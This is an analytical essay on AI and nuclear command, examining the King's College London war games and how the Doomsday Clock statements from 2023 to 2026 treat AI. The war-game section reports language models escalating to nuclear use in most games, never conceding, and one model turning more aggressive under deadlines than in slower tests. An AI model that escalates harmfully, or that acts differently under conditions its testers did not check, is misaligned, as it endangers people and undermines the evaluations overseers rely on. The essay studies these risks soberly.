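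The experiment measured how people respond to an automated threat, not whether any leader would dare to build the system. A real threat would also face the verification problem that Lin raises about treaties, since Russia could pretend to have automated its missiles and NATO might suspect a bluff. Still, Schwartz and Horowitz give the best reason to doubt Singer's confidence. He assumes that leaders will always want to keep control of the decision, but seeming to have lost control could help them in this kind of confrontation.

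### The King's College London war games

The most widely publicized study in this debate, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis, with no human decision-makers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. Both sides then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Each had a numerical value, up to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had a deadline, at which the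 side with more territory won.

Singer writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but the figure is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side took at least one action with a value of 450 or more, the level of a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. This may slightly overstate nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities has a value of 850, so a game with such a threat but no strike could be counted. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any use of nuclear weapons.

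The results for individual models vary more. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical level or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Critics object to the way Payne handled accidents. Any nuclear-level action in his games, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by one to three steps. Accidents never made an action milder, although in a real crisis an order can fail to arrive or a crew can refuse it. Full nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into attacks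 on cities. Payne acknowledges that GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the table comes entirely from accidents.

In roughly 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Accidents do not explain this, but the scoring may explain much of it, because the less aggressive side lost territory. One rule rewarded nuclear use, since a threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The scenarios also added pressure. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and a model that follows such instructions may just be playing the game well.

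But the three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of time.

The change in GPT-5.2 is the most useful finding for Slovic and Lin's argument. A defense ministry that tested the model in slow crises would have judged it cautious, but might have received very different advice when time was short. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and newer models have since replaced all three.

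The games can't show what a president would do with such advice. A human leader might follow it, ignore it or become more careful after reading it, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model told to lead a country to victory also has a different task from one that summarizes reports. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. That study compared the experts with the models, but how experts decide when a model is advising them remains an open question. To find out, researchers could put officials through the same crisis with and without AI reports, plant errors in some of the reports and give some groups much less time.

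## AI in the Doomsday Clock statements

The Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock each year in consultation with the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. The Clock began as a magazine cover in June 1947, when the main danger was a nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Bulletin first took climate change into account in 2007, according to an old Bulletin FAQ.

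The board explains each setting of the Clock in a main statement of a few pages, followed by longer sections on nuclear risk, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies. The latest statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), lists 17 board members, one of whom has no say in setting the time. Most are specialists in nuclear policy, climate or biology, and one, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, researches AI. Herbert Lin was on the board in January 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

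Diaz-Maurin isn't on the list either. John Mecklin is the statement's named editor and also edited the 2023 and 2024 statements. As nuclear affairs editor, Diaz-Maurin may have helped informally, but there is no evidence that he did, so the passages on AI can't be credited to him. He has made no known public comments on the Clock, at least in English.

Diaz-Maurin's only visible links to the AI passages in the statements are through colleagues. Mecklin edited the 2026 statement and wrote the Rome article with him six months later. Lin spoke for the board about AI in January 2025, and Diaz-Maurin edited Lin's article with Slovic the next year. The 2027 statement will probably have a new editor, since Salon (2026) reported in June that Mecklin was retiring after 15 years.

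### The statements from 2023 to 2026

| Year | Time to midnight | Where AI appears | Nuclear danger from AI | What the board asked for on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Nowhere | None | Nothing |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | In its own section and under biology | AI in control of nuclear weapons | Wider global governance, with agreed rules for areas such as the military |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Under biology, disruptive technologies and disinformation | Machines making decisions about nuclear use | Talks among the United States, China and Russia on all the threats |
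| 2026 | 85 seconds | Under biology and disruptive technologies, and once in passing under nuclear risk | Too much reliance on AI in decision support | Talks among the same three countries on guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command |

In 2023 the board moved the Clock forward from 100 seconds, "largely (though not exclusively)" because of the war in Ukraine (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *A time of unprecedented danger*, 2023). It mainly called for talks with Russia, including military-to-military contacts. The statement's section on disruptive technologies covers disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, drones and satellites, but not AI.

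Even so, the full 2023 statement deals with some of the same problems. The board worried that US satellites designed to track mobile missile launchers would make a preemptive attack possible and alarm Russia and China. It was more hopeful about large groups of small satellites, which could make early warning systems harder to destroy.

A year later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) gave AI its own section, headed "The dangers of AI". The board wrote that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons "could indeed pose a direct existential threat to humanity." It also feared AI-made disinformation, weapons that choose their own targets, and chatbots that help people make biological weapons. The main statement's paragraphs on nuclear threats do not mention AI.

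In its longer text on AI, the board imagined someone connecting the nuclear launch button to ChatGPT. It wrote that this would threaten humanity's existence, but that the threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI." The board reasoned that AI can do physical harm only when connected to devices that act on the physical world.

The link can also be a person, such as the misled leader in Slovic and Lin's article. The board warned that false information from AI could stop the world from dealing with nuclear war, but it was thinking of public debate, not of a leader in a crisis.

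In 2025 the board moved the Clock by one second, and its main statement no longer had a separate section on AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) notes that armies had used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East. The board asked how far machines would be allowed to make military decisions, including "those related to the use of nuclear weapons."

In the press release *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), Lin asked "how and when, if at all," AI should support the final decision, even if a human always makes it. Biden and Xi's promise two months earlier had left that question open.

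### AI in the 2026 statement

In the one paragraph of the 2026 main statement that is mostly about AI, the board discusses false information generated by language models, the spread of AI through the US, Russian and Chinese defense sectors, and disinformation. It also criticizes Donald Trump for revoking an earlier order on AI safety. The board mentions nuclear command only in the last of four suggestions at the end, where it proposes talks on "meaningful guidelines" for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems."

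In the section on disruptive technologies on the Bulletin's website, the board considers AI in logistics and planning "relatively benign" but is concerned about its use in command and control, especially of nuclear weapons. It cites the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI could conceivably become part of decision-support systems. The board responds that even with a human in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger."

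A *black box* is a system whose users can't see how it reaches its results. If such a system estimated a 90 percent chance of an attack, a president's advisers could accept or reject the number, but they couldn't find out which sensor readings it came from.

This is the board's most useful passage on the subject in the four years, because it describes a danger that remains even when a person gives the order. But it is only three sentences long and doesn't explain how much dependence is too much. The board also seems too relaxed about using AI in nuclear planning, because an AI error in a strike plan could go unnoticed for years and then limit the president's choices in a crisis.

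The section on nuclear risk mentions AI once. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' text, the race to deploy new military uses of AI appears beside the races to settle the moon and put weapons in space, as an example of great-power rivalry. The board ends that section with three recommendations:

- The United States and Russia should keep to the main limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, exchange data and begin new talks.
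- Nuclear adversaries should discuss their doctrines and plans and set up channels for use in a crisis.
- Nuclear states should promise not to resume explosive testing and should support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

None of these is about AI, though the crisis channels would help with false alarms of any kind. The section on disruptive technologies has no recommendation on nuclear command either. The board asks for guidelines in the main statement but never says what they should contain. A government that agreed would have to look elsewhere for a proposal, such as Kimball's rules or the Rome Declaration.

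### How much of the 2026 move was about AI?

In June 2026, Singer wrote in AI Frontiers that fear of "the incorporation of AI into nuclear decision-making" was so great that the Bulletin moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight. He puts the phrase in quotation marks, but it appears in neither the 2026 statement nor the press release.

The board blamed the move on a "failure of leadership" and did not say how much each risk contributed to the four seconds. The statement's opening paragraph lists nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence". Between that paragraph and the closing suggestions, nuclear weapons, climate change and biology get two paragraphs each, while AI and the rise of autocracy get one each. Length is a crude measure of importance, but it doesn't suggest that AI was the main reason for the move.

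The nuclear paragraphs are also much more concrete. The board describes three conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and US air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June. It also cites the approaching end of New START, China's growing arsenal, US plans for a new missile defense system called Golden Dome, and a possible return to nuclear testing. These would be good reasons to move the Clock even if AI did not exist.

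By contrast, the board wrote about what is "conceivable" and what "could" happen with AI in nuclear decisions. It was more definite about biology, stating that the risk of harm from misuse of AI tools had increased over the past year. If AI did push the Clock forward, biological weapons are a more likely reason than nuclear command.

Two board members' comments in the press release, Starkey (2026), also treat AI and nuclear weapons separately. Jon Wolfsthal, who spoke about nuclear weapons, said it was "almost impossible to identify a nuclear issue that got better" in 2025, and did not mention AI. Steve Fetter, who spoke about technology, attacked Trump's approach to AI regulation and did not mention nuclear weapons.

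Singer's claim is an exaggeration, but it has some basis. The press release lists AI among the major factors, and the board included nuclear command in its four suggestions. News coverage may also have given AI more prominence than the board did. The headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) lists AI before climate change and nuclear war, while the article lists it last. The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* (2026) has a subheading about AI in military systems, though its first sentence begins with the conduct of the nuclear powers and ends with "AI worries".

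### One number for several risks

The main objection to the Clock is that one number can't measure such different dangers. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days, while climate change does its damage over decades. The statements contain no formula for combining them. AI is especially hard to separate out because it affects several of the other risks. If a forged video led to a nuclear war, nuclear weapons, AI and disinformation would all be causes, and nobody could sensibly decide how many of the Clock's seconds to attribute to each.

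A second on the Clock doesn't have a fixed meaning either. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the Bulletin moved the Clock forward five minutes, from 14 minutes to midnight to 9. In 2026, it moved the Clock four seconds for three conflicts, the end of New START and all the other dangers combined. Taken literally, these moves imply that the 1998 tests were 75 times as important as everything cited in 2026, which is absurd. The board now makes very small moves partly because the Clock has little room left before midnight.

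The Clock is also hard to use for comparisons with the past. Singer notes that it stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban Missile Crisis, more than eight times as far from midnight as it is now. Few people would conclude that the world is eight times as dangerous. When The Brussels Times asked Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, about 1962 and 2023 for *'Real and palpable fear'*, she acknowledged that degrees of danger are hard to compare.

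The Bulletin replies that the Clock is a symbol. In its answers to readers' questions, it calls the Clock "a metaphor, a reminder of the perils we must address". Daniel Holz, the board's chair, said in the 2025 press release that the Clock's purpose is to start a global conversation. The time is based on expert judgment. In the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), Bronson called that year's setting a decision that the experts "do not take lightly".

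This is a fair defense of having a Clock. There is no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate a probability, so everyone has to rely on judgment, and a warning can be useful without being a measurement. But the board also uses the language of measurement. It wrote in 2025 that every second of delay "increases the probability of global disaster", and it calls 85 seconds the closest the Clock has ever been to catastrophe. Salon treats the Clock as an attempt to gauge the likelihood of a catastrophe, and most readers probably do too. If the Clock is a symbol, the record means only that the 2026 board chose a time closer to midnight than any earlier board did.

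The board could keep the Clock and be clearer about AI. Each member could rate the danger of nuclear war twice, once as things stand and once assuming that no state used AI in its nuclear command or intelligence work. The ratings would still be opinions, and some members would find the second question very hard to answer. But the gap between each member's two ratings would show roughly how much AI worried them, and readers could see how far the members disagreed.

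For now, the wording of the statements is a better guide to the board's view of AI than the Clock's time. The Clock moved ten seconds in 2023, when the board did not mention AI, and stayed still in 2024, when AI had its own section. Over the next two years, the board's concern shifted from a computer controlling nuclear weapons to a person relying on a computer, but this change can't be inferred from how far the Clock moved.
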